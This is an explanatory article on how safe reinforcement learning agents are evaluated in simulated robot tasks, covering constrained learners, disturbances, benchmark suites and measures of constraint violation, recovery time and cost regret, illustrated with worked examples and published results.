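# Evaluating safe reinforcement learning in simulated tasks with disturbances

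## Constrained learners, disturbances and the phases of an experiment

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts itself to score higher next time. In safe reinforcement learning, the program must still earn a high score, but a separate tally of unsafe behaviour must stay below a limit that a person chooses. Researchers do most of this work in physics simulators, where a robot can crash thousands of times without causing real damage. Some also change the simulated world partway through, by weakening a motor or corrupting a sensor, to test whether the program still behaves safely.

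### A robot with a speed limit

The half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that has to run forward, illustrates the basic terms. The program that controls it is the *agent*. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), the agent reads 17 numbers at each step, the positions and speeds of the body parts, and outputs six, which set the torques at the joints. The *policy* is the rule that turns readings into torques, in practice a neural network. After each action, the simulator computes a *reward*, here the forward speed minus a small penalty for large torques. A run, called an *episode*, stops after 1,000 steps in the standard version, according to Gymnasium's documentation page *Half Cheetah*. The sum of an episode's rewards is its *return*.

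The speed limit is 3.2096 metres per second. Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* page explains that the designers trained Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that does not account for safety, for a million steps and set the limit at half the top speed it reached. At every step the simulator records a *cost* of 1 if the robot is above the limit and 0 if not. The *episodic cost* is therefore the number of steps the robot spent above the limit, from 0 to 1,000.

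This task is designed so that reward and safety conflict. In *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), PPO reached a return of about 7,014 on it with an episodic cost of 933, which means it was speeding on roughly 93% of steps.

### An average, a probability, or a rule without exceptions

The usual formal statement of such a task is the *constrained Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward. The constrained version adds a cost $c$ and a *cost limit* $d$, and asks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

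$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\right] \le d ,$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over the episodes that the policy produces. A *constrained learner* is an agent that trains on this problem. The case for it as a common standard comes from Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A designer who folds safety into the reward has to guess a penalty. If the guess is too low the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too high the agent may learn nothing at all. With a limit, the designer states the tolerable amount of unsafe behaviour directly. Ji and colleagues use $d = 25$, which allows the half-cheetah to speed for 25 of its 1,000 steps.

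The constraint limits the average cost over episodes, so two runners can behave differently and both satisfy it. One runner might speed for 25 steps in every episode, while another never speeds in 39 episodes out of 40 but speeds for the whole of the fortieth. Both have an expected cost of exactly 25, which the constraint allows.

A *chance constraint* distinguishes the runner that has a rare disaster from the one that regularly speeds by a little. In the form that Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) give in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, it caps the probability that an episode contains any unsafe step. With a 5% cap, the first runner passes and the second fails. Both fail if the rule must hold at every step of every episode. Coursey and colleagues call a constraint on the average *soft* and one that permits no violation *hard*. Nearly all the benchmark results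 in this field concern soft constraints.

The probability that an episode contains an unsafe step can never exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so a cost limit of 0.05 would guarantee that a 5% chance constraint is met. A limit of 25 gives no such guarantee, since a probability never exceeds 1 anyway. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this bound. For a target probability $p$ and an episode of $T+1$ steps, each unsafe step has a cost of $1 - p/(T+1)$, each safe step has a cost of $-p/(T+1)$, and the limit is zero. Any policy that meets this constraint also meets the chance constraint, but a policy can meet the chance constraint without meeting this one, as the runner with the rare disaster shows.

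That result is exact only when all steps count equally, and in theoretical work they usually don't. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) multiplies the cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, speeding at step 500 counts less than a hundredth as much as speeding at the start. A runner that speeds on a quarter of its steps, evenly spread, has a discounted cost of about 25 and an undiscounted episodic cost of 250. Benchmarks generally report the undiscounted figure. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) defines the constraint on discounted cost from every possible starting state, but judges a policy by its undiscounted cost averaged over 128 episodes. The reported number is easier to read, but it isn't quite the quantity in the definition.

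### How the learners pursue the limit

*Lagrangian methods* penalize cost. The best-known one, PPO-Lag, multiplies the amount by which cost exceeds $d$ by $\lambda$ and subtracts the result from the return. It raises $\lambda$ while the agent is over the limit and lowers it while the agent is under. The policy can break the limit while $\lambda$ is still too low, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against confusing the method with a hard safety filter.

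*Trust-region methods* restrict how far the policy may move in one update. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, looks in a small region around the current policy and takes the step that most improves reward among those whose predicted cost stays within $d$. Because the prediction is a local approximation, the guarantee is only of near-satisfaction: expected cost after an update may exceed $d$ by up to

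$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the region and $\epsilon$ measures how much, in the worst state, the new policy's choice of action changes expected future cost. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the denominator alone multiplies everything above it by 10,000, so the bound can be very loose.

*Runtime filters* intervene on actions as the agent takes them. A *shield* checks each proposed action and replaces those that would lead to an unsafe state. A *recovery policy*, used in *MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), is a second policy that takes over when a learned estimate of the risk of a future violation exceeds a threshold. Both rely on a model or estimate that a disturbance can make wrong.

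*CSPO* (2026), for example, uses a finer classification that separates augmented Lagrangian and penalty methods from plain primal-dual methods such as PPO-Lag. PPO-Lag and CPO remain the usual points of comparison. On the half-cheetah, Ji and colleagues measured a return of 3,025 and an episodic cost of 0 for PPO-Lag, against 2,738 and 5.7 for CPO. Both earned less than half of PPO's return, roughly as expected when the limit is half of PPO's speed. The final averages don't show how cost varied during training, when PPO-Lag swung between far above and far below the limit more than CPO did across the suite.

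Rankings like this generalize poorly. Ray and colleagues had found CPO much worse than PPO-Lag at keeping to the cost limit across their 18 constrained environments. Results differ even between implementations of the same algorithm. On a task in which a wheeled robot presses buttons among hazards, Ji and colleagues recorded a cost of 1.75 times the limit for CPO in their own implementation and 3.65 times in OpenAI's older one.

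### Writing down a disturbance

A *disturbance* is a change to the agent's actions, its observations or the dynamics of its environment. One can write a disturbed environment as

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t,\, \tilde{a}_t,\, \phi,\, w_t).$$

The next state depends on the current state $s_t$, the action $\tilde{a}_t$ as it reaches the robot, physical parameters $\phi$ such as mass or friction, and random noise $w_t$. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives a general model of this kind, in which the agent also chooses its action from a possibly corrupted observation $\tilde{s}_t$ instead of the true state.

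For the half-cheetah, a motor that delivers 80% of the requested torque changes $\tilde{a}_t$, a missing leg changes $\phi$, and gusts of wind enter through $w_t$. A noisy speed sensor changes only $\tilde{s}_t$. The robot's physics stay the same, but the measured speed may be under the limit when the true speed is over it. A simulator that scores the true speed will then record violations that the agent cannot detect.

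Two of the navigation tasks in *MESA* are about the simplest case, with dynamics $s_{t+1} = A s_t + B a_t + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise. A new environment is a new pair of matrices $A$ and $B$. The agent can't observe the change directly, so it has to infer it from the results of its actions. Luo and colleagues point out that the unsafe states stay the same when the dynamics change, while the behaviour that leads to them may be quite different. This applies well beyond their own tasks. The half-cheetah's limit is still 3.2096 metres per second after it loses a leg, but torques that used to keep it below that speed may no longer do so. The experimenter chooses how strong the disturbance is, how often it occurs and what distribution it comes from.

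### Training, adaptation and test

An experiment with disturbances has up to three phases. In the *training phase*, the agent learns before it encounters the disturbance researchers will evaluate it under. In the *adaptation phase*, it updates itself on data from the new conditions. In the *test phase*, researchers score the agent, which may or may not keep learning.

*MESA* separates these phases fairly cleanly. Luo and colleagues first train the risk estimate on recorded data from many environments with different dynamics. They then update it on a dataset 10 to 100 times smaller than the training sets, recorded in an unseen environment. Finally, the agent learns its task in that environment while they count violations, so their test phase includes learning.

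Coursey and colleagues combine the training and adaptation phases. Their half-cheetah keeps learning through eight stages of a million steps each, as it loses its back leg, regains it, later loses the front one, and so on. Each stage is both an adaptation phase for the current damage and a training phase for later damage. They also assume that the agent is told when each change happens, but a real robot with a failing joint would seldom get this information.

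A violation means something different in each phase. During training in a simulator it harms nothing, as Ray and colleagues acknowledge. They still count every unsafe training step because they expected that some problems would be too hard to simulate and that training would move into the real world. The training count therefore matters if a method is meant to learn on hardware, and much less if a finished policy will be copied onto the machine.

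Violations in the adaptation phase are harder to excuse because they represent what a deployed machine would do in the minutes or hours after something broke, possibly with people nearby. Coursey and colleagues call even transient violations in this phase unacceptable for physical systems, although they study a soft constraint, which tolerates some. The number of violations also depends on where the adaptation data come from. In *MESA*, the update uses existing data, so the agent commits no new violations during it, and any that occurred while those data were being recorded are not the agent's.

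A violation in the test phase is evidence about the policy that somebody would use. If the agent has stopped learning, the fraction of unsafe episodes estimates how often a user would see them under the same conditions. The fraction also reflects violations caused by the learning process if the agent is still updating its policy.

### The simulator suites

OpenAI released Safety Gym in 2019 because papers on safe exploration each used their own tasks, which made their results hard to compare. It has three robots that move to goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. Safety Gym randomises the obstacle layout every episode, which tests whether the agent generalises to new layouts, but not to changes in the robot's physics.

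Safety Gym is now mostly of historical interest. The software that connected it to its physics engine, MuJoCo, stopped receiving updates after 2021. Ji and colleagues built Safety-Gymnasium in 2023 as a maintained successor, adding robots, tasks with several agents, richer camera input, the speed-limit tasks and a library of 16 algorithms.

Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) built *safe-control-gym* for a different purpose, to let control engineers and reinforcement learning researchers test their methods on the same problems. It simulates small systems (a pole balanced on a cart and simplified quadrotor drones) and supplies their equations of motion to methods that need them. Its constraints apply at every step. It can also add repeatable disturbances to actions, observations and inertial properties, or push the robot with external forces.

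Robust-Gymnasium, from Gu and colleagues, focuses on disturbances and has more than sixty tasks, some of which test safety. It can apply disturbances at every point of the loop between agent and environment. *CRAX*, the newest of the five, focuses on speed. Tomilin and colleagues moved the whole training loop onto graphics processors and report training up to 200 times faster than on comparable suites that run on ordinary processors. Faster training strengthens the evidence by allowing more repeats. They trained each method for 500 million steps with ten *seeds* (independent repeats) and found that none of the seven safe methods performed best everywhere.

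Researchers who want both a cost limit and a change in dynamics often modify a suite themselves. Coursey and colleagues made their damaged half-cheetah by deleting a leg from the file that describes the robot.

### What researchers report

These experiments mainly measure violations, adaptation speed and return. A *violation* can be a single unsafe step, or an episode or stretch of training whose cost exceeds the limit, and the choice of definition changes the count substantially. Adaptation speed is how soon after a disturbance the agent gets back within its limit or to a useful return.

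Papers combine these measures differently. Ray and colleagues report the policy's return and episodic cost, along with the average cost per step over all of training. Luo and colleagues plot cumulative violations beside learning curves. Coursey and colleagues add *forgetting*, the drop in the agent's return when a condition it had already mastered comes back.

The three numbers are hard to interpret separately. Coursey and colleagues point out that a poor policy usually does not violate the safety constraint in the speed-limit tasks. For example, a half-cheetah that stands still never exceeds the speed limit, with or without its back leg, but it also earns no reward for running.

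## Measuring how often and how badly a constraint is broken

An episodic cost describes a single episode. To judge a policy, researchers usually freeze it, run it for many episodes and reduce the resulting costs to one or two numbers. There are several ways to do this, and they can disagree badly even about policies that all satisfy the constraint. (Violations that pile up while an agent is still learning need a separate count.)

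### Three policies with the same average

Suppose three policies each run for 100 episodes of 1,000 steps, with a cost of 1 per unsafe step and a limit $d$ of 25 on mean episodic cost. Policy A has 20 isolated unsafe steps in every episode. Policy B has 200 unsafe steps in a row in 10 episodes and none in the other 90. Policy C is unsafe from start to finish in 2 episodes and never in the other 98. Each policy takes 2,000 unsafe steps in total, so each has a mean episodic cost of 20 and meets the limit.

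In the table below, $N$ is the number of episodes, $C_i$ is the cost of episode $i$, $T_i$ is its length and $M_i$ is its longest unbroken run of unsafe steps. $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and $(x)_+$ is $x$ when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. $C_{(1)}, C_{(2)}, \ldots$ are the episode costs sorted from highest to lowest, and $k$ is 5% of $N$.

| Measure | Formula | A | B | C |
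|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean episodic cost | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i C_i$ | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Cost per step | $\sum_i C_i \,/\, \sum_i T_i$ | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Episodes over the limit | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[C_i > d]$ | 0% | 10% | 2% |
| Episodes with any unsafe step | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[C_i > 0]$ | 100% | 10% | 2% |
| Mean excess cost in violating episodes | $\sum_i (C_i - d)_+ \,/\, \sum_i \mathbf{1}[C_i > d]$ | none | 175 | 975 |
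| Mean of the worst 5% of episodes | $\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} C_{(j)}$ | 20 | 200 | 400 |
| Longest unsafe run, in steps | $\max_i M_i$ | 1 | 200 | 1,000 |

Which policy is worst depends on what an unsafe step represents. If an unsafe step is a small paint scrape, all three policies do the same damage. If it is a motor running above its rated temperature, policy A probably does no harm and policy C may burn the motor out. If it is a collision with a person, policy A is by far the worst because it hits somebody in every episode.

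### What the simple counts leave out

Like the mean, cost per step does not show how unsafe steps are spread. When every episode runs to full length, it is just the mean on a different scale.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, report the cost per step of each test episode. They use a cost of 0 or 1 on all six of their tasks, on the grounds that anything finer needs expert knowledge of the task. Any measure based on such a cost ignores how bad an unsafe step was. In their experiment with a four-legged robot and a speed limit of 1.5 metres per second, an agent trained without any constraint exceeded the limit on 95% of test steps, and a Lagrangian learner exceeded it on 27%. These percentages would be the same whether the robots were slightly too fast or going at twice the limit.

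The omission is more serious for robots that grind, insert parts or massage people. With a force limit of 5 newtons, a 0-or-1 cost records a step at 6 newtons and a step at 600 identically. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) defines physical safety for such work through bounds on the contact force, its rate of change and its impulse (force accumulated over time). It also discusses limits meant to reduce rare, damaging force spikes.

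The fraction of episodes over the limit is closer to what a user would notice, and it can differ a lot between policies with similar means. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, provide a good example. Active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) is an engineering technique that estimates whatever is pushing a system off course and cancels it. They use it to adjust the penalty $\lambda$ in a Lagrangian method, and compare it with an older controller-based rule called PID. (The "disturbance" in the name is drift and noise in the learning process, not a change to the robot.)

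On a swimming robot with a limit of 25, their four trained policies had mean costs between 16.8 and 22.4, so all four passed. Yet between 12% and 38% of episodes exceeded the limit. The two measures also ranked the policies differently:

| Policy on the swimming robot | Mean episodic cost | Episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with PID | 22.4 | 28.0% |
| PPO with ADRC | 16.8 | 14.2% |
| TRPO with PID | 21.3 | 37.9% |
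| TRPO with ADRC | 19.0 | 12.2% |

With the PID rule, TRPO (trust region policy optimisation) had a slightly lower mean cost than PPO but broke the limit in many more episodes.

The fraction of episodes over the limit treats an episode with 26 unsafe steps the same as one with 1,000, so researchers often also report the mean excess cost of the violating episodes. This mean can rise when a policy gets safer. For example, with a limit of 25, a policy whose violating episodes are ten at a cost of 30 and one at 1,000 has a mean excess of about 93. If the policy stops committing the ten mild violations and nothing else changes, the mean rises to 975.

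The magnitude of violation also depends on which episodes are averaged. The definition in the ADRC study divides the total excess by the number of violating episodes, but the published numbers don't fit that definition. For TRPO with a plain Lagrangian penalty, on a task where a racing car presses buttons, 87.31% of training episodes exceeded the limit of 25, the magnitude was 33.07 and the mean cost was 57.34. If 33.07 were the average over violating episodes, the mean cost could be at most about $25 + 0.8731 \times 33.07 \approx 53.9$. If it is the average over all episodes, with the safe ones counted as zero, the mean cost could be at most 58.07, which is consistent with the reported 57.34.

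In the study's swimming robot task, replacing PID with ADRC in TRPO cut the share of training episodes over the limit from 35.4% to 11.3% but raised the violation magnitude from 1.78 to 2.44. Dividing each magnitude by its violation rate suggests that a violating episode exceeded the limit by about 5 under PID and about 22 under ADRC. For PPO, the figures are roughly 6 and 22. ADRC therefore made violations much rarer on this task, but the remaining ones were probably several times larger.

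### The worst few per cent

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the mean cost of the worst episodes, for some chosen share such as 5%. It separates all three example policies at 5%, but policies B and C tie at 200 when the share is 10%. CVaR also doesn't show how costs vary among the worst episodes. Policy C's value of 400 at 5% averages two completely unsafe episodes with three flawless ones.

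The usual formula for CVaR can fail when most episodes have zero cost. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) defines CVaR as the average over all outcomes at or above a cut-off, which for a 5% share is the 95th percentile. For policy C, the 95th percentile is 0. Every episode has a cost of at least 0, so the formula averages all 100 episodes and gives 20. Averaging the five episodes with the highest costs avoids this problem.

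Eckel and colleagues report the mean cost over the worst half of episodes as well as over all episodes. On a navigation task with a cost limit of 25, the policy that CPO learned had a mean cost of 42.6 and a worst-half mean of 85.2. Because the worst-half mean is exactly double the overall mean, the better half of its episodes contained no unsafe steps. SAC-Lag, a Lagrangian learner that reuses old experience, had a clearly higher mean of 57.1 but a worst-half mean of 83.0, about the same as CPO's. These figures come from only ten test episodes for each of three seeds, so the near-tie is weak evidence about the algorithms, but it shows that a policy with a lower mean cost can still be about as unsafe in its worst episodes.

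### Runs of unsafe steps

Apart from the longest run, none of the measures so far depends on when the unsafe steps occur within an episode. Eckel and colleagues proposed *expected maximum consecutive cost steps* (EMCC) for this reason. They argue that staying in an unsafe region for a long time does more harm than occasionally crossing its edge, and they think brief crossings teach an agent more about where the edge is.

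To compute EMCC, one divides the episodes into batches. For each episode, one takes the longest unsafe run as a fraction of the episode's length, and then keeps the largest such fraction in each batch $D$. EMCC is the average over batches:

$$\mathrm{EMCC} = \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\max_{i \in D} \frac{M_i}{T_i}\right].$$

Eckel and colleagues apply this to training episodes, separately for each third of the run. They also combine it with CVaR, averaging only the batches with the highest values. The batches would consist of test episodes if the policy were frozen.

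Their main test bed is Circle2D, a small environment they built for quick experiments. The agent earns reward for getting close to the centre of a circle, but most of the circle is forbidden and costs 1 per step. Episodes last at most 50 steps, and the cost limit is 5. They trained five algorithms for a million steps each, with three seeds. At the hardest level, CPO and WCSAC, an algorithm that constrains the CVaR of cost instead of its mean, were both unsafe on 11% of training steps. But in the last third of training, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50. In its worst batches, WCSAC stayed in the forbidden region for about half an episode at a time.

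The trained policies ranked in the opposite order. CPO's final policy had a mean cost of 8.28, well over the limit, while WCSAC's had a mean cost of 0.01. EMCC measured how the agents explored, which in this case was a poor predictor of the final policy's cost.

An agent that ignores the constraint can also have a low EMCC. On three of the four Circle2D levels, TRPO-Lag learned to drive straight through the forbidden region. It spent about 9 steps of each 50-step episode there, nearly double the limit, but 9 steps in a row is only 18% of an episode. TRPO-Lag therefore had the lowest EMCC of the five algorithms late in training. Eckel and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve. In the worked example, policy A has an EMCC of 0.001 although it violates the constraint in every episode.

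A less obvious difficulty is that changing the batch size can change the EMCC of the same policy. If only the top tenth of batches are kept and each batch is a single episode, policies B and C both have an EMCC of 0.2. With ten episodes per batch, policy B stays at 0.2 but policy C rises to 1.0, because the one batch that counts now contains a completely unsafe episode.

Taking a maximum over more episodes raises the EMCC, which affects the published comparisons. Eckel and colleagues used batches of 10 or 20 episodes for algorithms that learn only from fresh data, such as CPO and TRPO-Lag, and batches of one for algorithms that reuse stored data, such as SAC-Lag and WCSAC. The Circle2D contrast between CPO and WCSAC is more convincing as a result, since CPO scored lower despite its larger batches. Other results are less convincing. On a Safety-Gymnasium task where a robot circles inside a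 bounded area, TRPO-Lag had an EMCC of 0.58 in the last third of training and SAC-Lag had 0.21, even though SAC-Lag was unsafe on about twice as many training steps. Eckel and colleagues take the lower EMCC as a sign that SAC-Lag explored more safely, but some of the gap may be an artefact of using 20 episodes per batch for TRPO-Lag and one for SAC-Lag.

### The curve behind the average

Instead of choosing one number, one can plot the whole distribution of cost. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a *violation-depth profile*. Let $G_t$ be the total cost up to step $t$. The profile at depth $b$ is the expected discounted time during which that running total is at least $b$:

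$$\Omega_\pi(b) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}[G_t \ge b]\right].$$

The area under this curve, multiplied by $1-\gamma$, is the mean discounted cost.

The idea is easier to follow without discounting, as the fraction of episodes whose final cost is at least $b$. For policy A, this fraction is 100% up to $b = 20$ and zero beyond. For policy B, it is 10% up to $b = 200$, and for policy C, it is 2% up to $b = 1{,}000$. Plotted against $b$, each policy's fraction forms a rectangle with an area of 20, which is the mean episodic cost. The rectangle's height shows how common violations are, and its width shows how severe they are.

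Milosevic and colleagues used the profile to find out when their training method, *stochastic decision horizons*, would respect an ordinary cost limit. After a step with cost $c$, the agent's reward continues to count only with probability $e^{-\lambda c}$, where $\lambda$ sets how harshly violations are penalized. The method keeps no running total of cost, but it controls a survival probability, $\mathbb{E}[e^{-\lambda G}]$, where $G$ is the running total at a random time. If the profile is an exponential with the right starting height, $(1-\gamma)\,\Omega_\pi(b) = e^{-b/\tau}$, then the mean discounted cost is $\tau$ and the survival probability is $1/(1+\lambda\tau)$. Limiting the mean discounted cost to $d$ is then equivalent to keeping the survival probability at or above $1/(1+\lambda d)$, which is 0.5 for $d = 25$ and $\lambda = 0.04$.

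For cost distributions of other shapes, this link between survival probability and mean cost does not hold. Applying the same formula to the final costs in the worked example gives a survival probability of about 0.45 for policy A, 0.90 for policy B and 0.98 for policy C. Policy A would fail a test based on survival probability even though its mean cost is within the limit, and policy C, which had the two disasters, would do best, because further unsafe steps hardly change $e^{-\lambda G}$ once an episode has accumulated a large cost. Milosevic and colleagues prove this in general: the survival probability at a given $\lambda$ can stay fixed while the mean cost grows without limit.

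They then compared profiles with results on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. The profiles for the half-cheetah and a four-legged robot came closest to the simple exponential. On a task where a car-like robot presses buttons, the curve was nearly exponential but started at the wrong height, and their fixed-$\lambda$ learner either exceeded the cost limit or lost most of its reward. On a navigation task, the profile gave no clear prediction. Their learner was over the limit there after one million steps but met it after three million, with a mean cost of 23.3.

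The plotted profiles came from agents trained without any constraint. A profile depends on the policy as much as on the task, so a constrained learner may well have a different one. The approach is promising as a diagnostic, but it was tested on only eight tasks.

### Where the limit sits

The fraction of episodes over the limit can be very sensitive to the limit. In the worked example, lowering $d$ from 25 to 19 raises the fraction for policy A from 0% to 100% but leaves policies B and C at 10% and 2%.

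The limit also changes what agents learn. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, study agents that have to infer a safety constraint from comparisons between pairs of trajectories. They tested three such methods on six Safety-Gymnasium tasks, along with PPO-Lag, which received the true cost. In the main experiments each task had its own limit, looser for harder tasks. They then repeated the experiments with a limit of 20 everywhere. PPO-Lag's returns changed as follows:

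| Task | Task-specific limit | Return at that limit | Return at a limit of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 5 | 2,619 | 2,803 |
| Walker | 5 | 3,057 | 3,075 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5,876 | 6,248 |
| Goal | 20 | 23.50 | 23.50 |
| Push | 35 | 4.77 | 1.81 |
| Button | 40 | 8.96 | 2.62 |

For the three running robots, a limit four times as loose raised return by 7% at most. Tightening the limit to 20 cut PPO-Lag's return by 62% on Push, where the robot moves a box to a target, and by 71% on Button. The other methods also lost return on both tasks, although one of them had already earned almost nothing on Push and a negative return on Button. The remaining three methods' returns on Push fell from between 3.20 and 4.77 to between 1.77 and 1.90, so the results at 20 alone would make these methods look about equally good at the task.

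Li and colleagues conclude that a uniform limit is uninformative, because it is trivial on easy tasks and infeasible on hard ones. Adjusting the limit to each task seems right for comparing algorithms, but it is an odd way to set a safety standard. A limit that rises from 20 to 40 because the task is harder reflects what current agents can manage, and people near a robot don't become more tolerant of collisions when its task is difficult.

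In the 2022 comparison, Zhang and colleagues observe that when the limit on total cost is close to zero, agents often stop improving or exceed the limit. A limit that low is easy to exceed over thousands of steps, and the total alone gives the algorithm little help in finding which actions caused the violation.

### Episodes that end early

Some simulators end an episode at the first violation. This can make a policy look much safer than it is, since an agent that fails early has fewer steps in which to fail again.

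Under such a rule, no episode can have a cost above 1, so every policy meets a limit of 25. In the worked example, the mean costs become 1 for policy A, 0.1 for policy B and 0.02 for policy C. Using cost per step doesn't fix this. If policy A's unsafe steps fall at random times, its episodes end after about 48 steps on average and its cost per step stays near 0.02. Policy C's two bad episodes end on their first step, so its cost per step falls to about 0.00002. Policies A and C had equal costs without the rule, but now differ by a factor of about 1,000, and C looks best even though its bad episodes would have stayed unsafe for 1,000 steps. The rule doesn't affect the fraction of episodes with any unsafe step, which remains the only unchanged measure at 100% for A, 10% for B and 2% for C.

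Even the share of episodes that contain a violation becomes misleading when episodes end early for another reason, such as a fall. Suppose each step has a 0.1% chance of being unsafe. About 63% of 1,000-step episodes will contain a violation, but if the agent tends to fall after 50 steps, only about 5% will.

The hopper, a one-legged robot, was the only task in the EMCC study whose episodes could end early. In the first third of training, TRPO-Lag had a lower episodic cost than SAC-LB, which uses a barrier function in place of the Lagrange multiplier, but its episodes were also much shorter. TRPO-Lag's EMCC was higher, at 0.85 against 0.76, and Eckel and colleagues conclude that SAC-LB explored more safely at that stage. The gap is modest for three seeds, and TRPO-Lag again had the larger batches. In the last third, TRPO-Lag had the lower EMCC, at 0.24 against 0.90. Whichever algorithm was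 safer, episodic cost can mislead when episode lengths differ.

Dividing by episode length, as EMCC does, can also overcorrect. An episode with 9 consecutive unsafe steps out of 10 scores 0.9, while one with 200 out of 1,000 scores 0.2. Averaging per-episode rates has a similar problem. If one episode has 5 unsafe steps out of 10 and another has none out of 1,000, the average rate is 25%, but about 0.5% of all steps are unsafe.

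The simplest remedy is to report episode lengths alongside costs. A better one, where the simulator allows it, is to let the episode continue after a violation. Milosevic and colleagues do this in one version of their method, which they call virtual termination. The agent stops earning credit for reward, but the simulation keeps running, so later unsafe steps can still be counted.

### Whether the mean is enough

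Mean episodic cost is a reasonable measure because, apart from discounting, it is the quantity that the constraint limits. It therefore tests whether an algorithm did what it was designed to do. PPO-Lag, for example, isn't designed to shorten its longest unsafe run, so a bad result on that measure reflects a problem with the formulation more than with the algorithm. The mean also requires no choice of tail share or batch size, and it uses every episode, whereas the worst 5% of 100 episodes is only five data points.

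Some harms do add up. Milosevic and colleagues give fuel and total exposure as examples, and Zhang and colleagues (2022) mention energy consumption. Wasting 20 units of a robot's battery charge on each of 100 trips and wasting 1,000 units on each of two trips both total 2,000 units, but the second pattern may leave the robot stranded.

A policy can keep its mean number of unsafe steps per episode within the limit and still exceed that limit in most episodes. For example, with a limit of 25 and 100 episodes, a policy can have 26 unsafe steps in 96 of them and still average 25.

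Ease of estimation is also less of an advantage than it seems, because it depends on the cost distribution not having a long tail. Li and colleagues describe how one violation can lead to more, because a robot that has hit an obstacle is more likely to be somewhere dangerous for the next few steps. Their sample of 5,000 trajectories from the Goal task had a long tail of high-cost episodes. Policy C is an extreme case. If each of its episodes has a 2% chance of being completely unsafe, about 13% of samples of 100 episodes would contain no unsafe episode, and their measured mean cost would be 0.

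Many safety limits apply to individual events rather than to a total accumulated over time. In their main experiments, which simulate human walking with up to 90 muscles, Milosevic and colleagues limit the force of each footfall to 1.3 times body weight. A harder footfall is a sign that the gait is getting worse, and softer ones don't make up for it. Zhang and colleagues (2022) likewise regard a limit at every time step as essential for avoiding accidents and damage.

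On balance, the mean episodic cost is a reasonable test of a learning algorithm but a poor description of how safe a policy is. Researchers can calculate the share of episodes over the limit and the mean of the worst 5% from the same list of episodic costs, without extra simulation. To find the longest run of unsafe steps, they need to save the step-by-step record, which the simulator already produces.

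## Measuring adaptation speed and the violations it costs

An agent that keeps learning after a disturbance may have a new policy every few episodes, so testing one frozen policy doesn't show how safe the agent is. Researchers instead track how long the agent stays over the cost limit and how far over it goes, or how much data it needs before it is useful again. The learner that adapts best by one of these measures is often not the best by another.

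### Three learners after the same shift

Suppose the dynamics of a task change at a known moment and the cost limit $d$ is 25 per episode. Learner 1 averages a cost of 100 per episode for 10 episodes before returning to within the limit. Learner 2 averages 30 for 40 episodes before recovering. Learner 3 averages 60 and is still over the limit when the experiment ends, 100 episodes after the change. Once they recover, learners 1 and 2 each have a cost of 20 per episode.

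*Recovery time* is the number of episodes from the start of the violation until the agent is within its limit again, which is 10 for learner 1 and 40 for learner 2. *Cumulative excess cost* is the total amount by which episodes exceed the limit $d$, $\sum_k (C_k - d)_+$, where $C_k$ is the cost of episode $k$. Learner 1 exceeds the limit by 75 in each of 10 episodes, a total of 750, and learner 2 by 5 in each of 40, a total of 200. Learner 1 therefore does better on recovery time and learner 2 on excess cost. If a factory has to stop its line whenever a robot is over the limit, learner 1 is better because it loses 10 episodes instead of 40. If the cost measures heat in a motor, learner 2 is probably safer.

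In learning theory, regret is a learner's total shortfall against some standard. *Cost regret* uses the limit $d$ as the standard and sums the expected cost minus $d$ for each policy the learner used. Some definitions count only the positive differences, while others let safe episodes offset unsafe ones.

| Over the 100 episodes after the shift | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learner 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
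| Recovery time, in episodes | 10 | 40 | more than 100 |
| Cumulative excess cost | 750 | 200 | 3,500 |
| Cost regret, with cancelling | 300 | −100 | 3,500 |

With cancelling, learner 2 ends up with negative regret even though it broke the limit 40 times in a row. Learner 1's regret would reach zero after 160 episodes.

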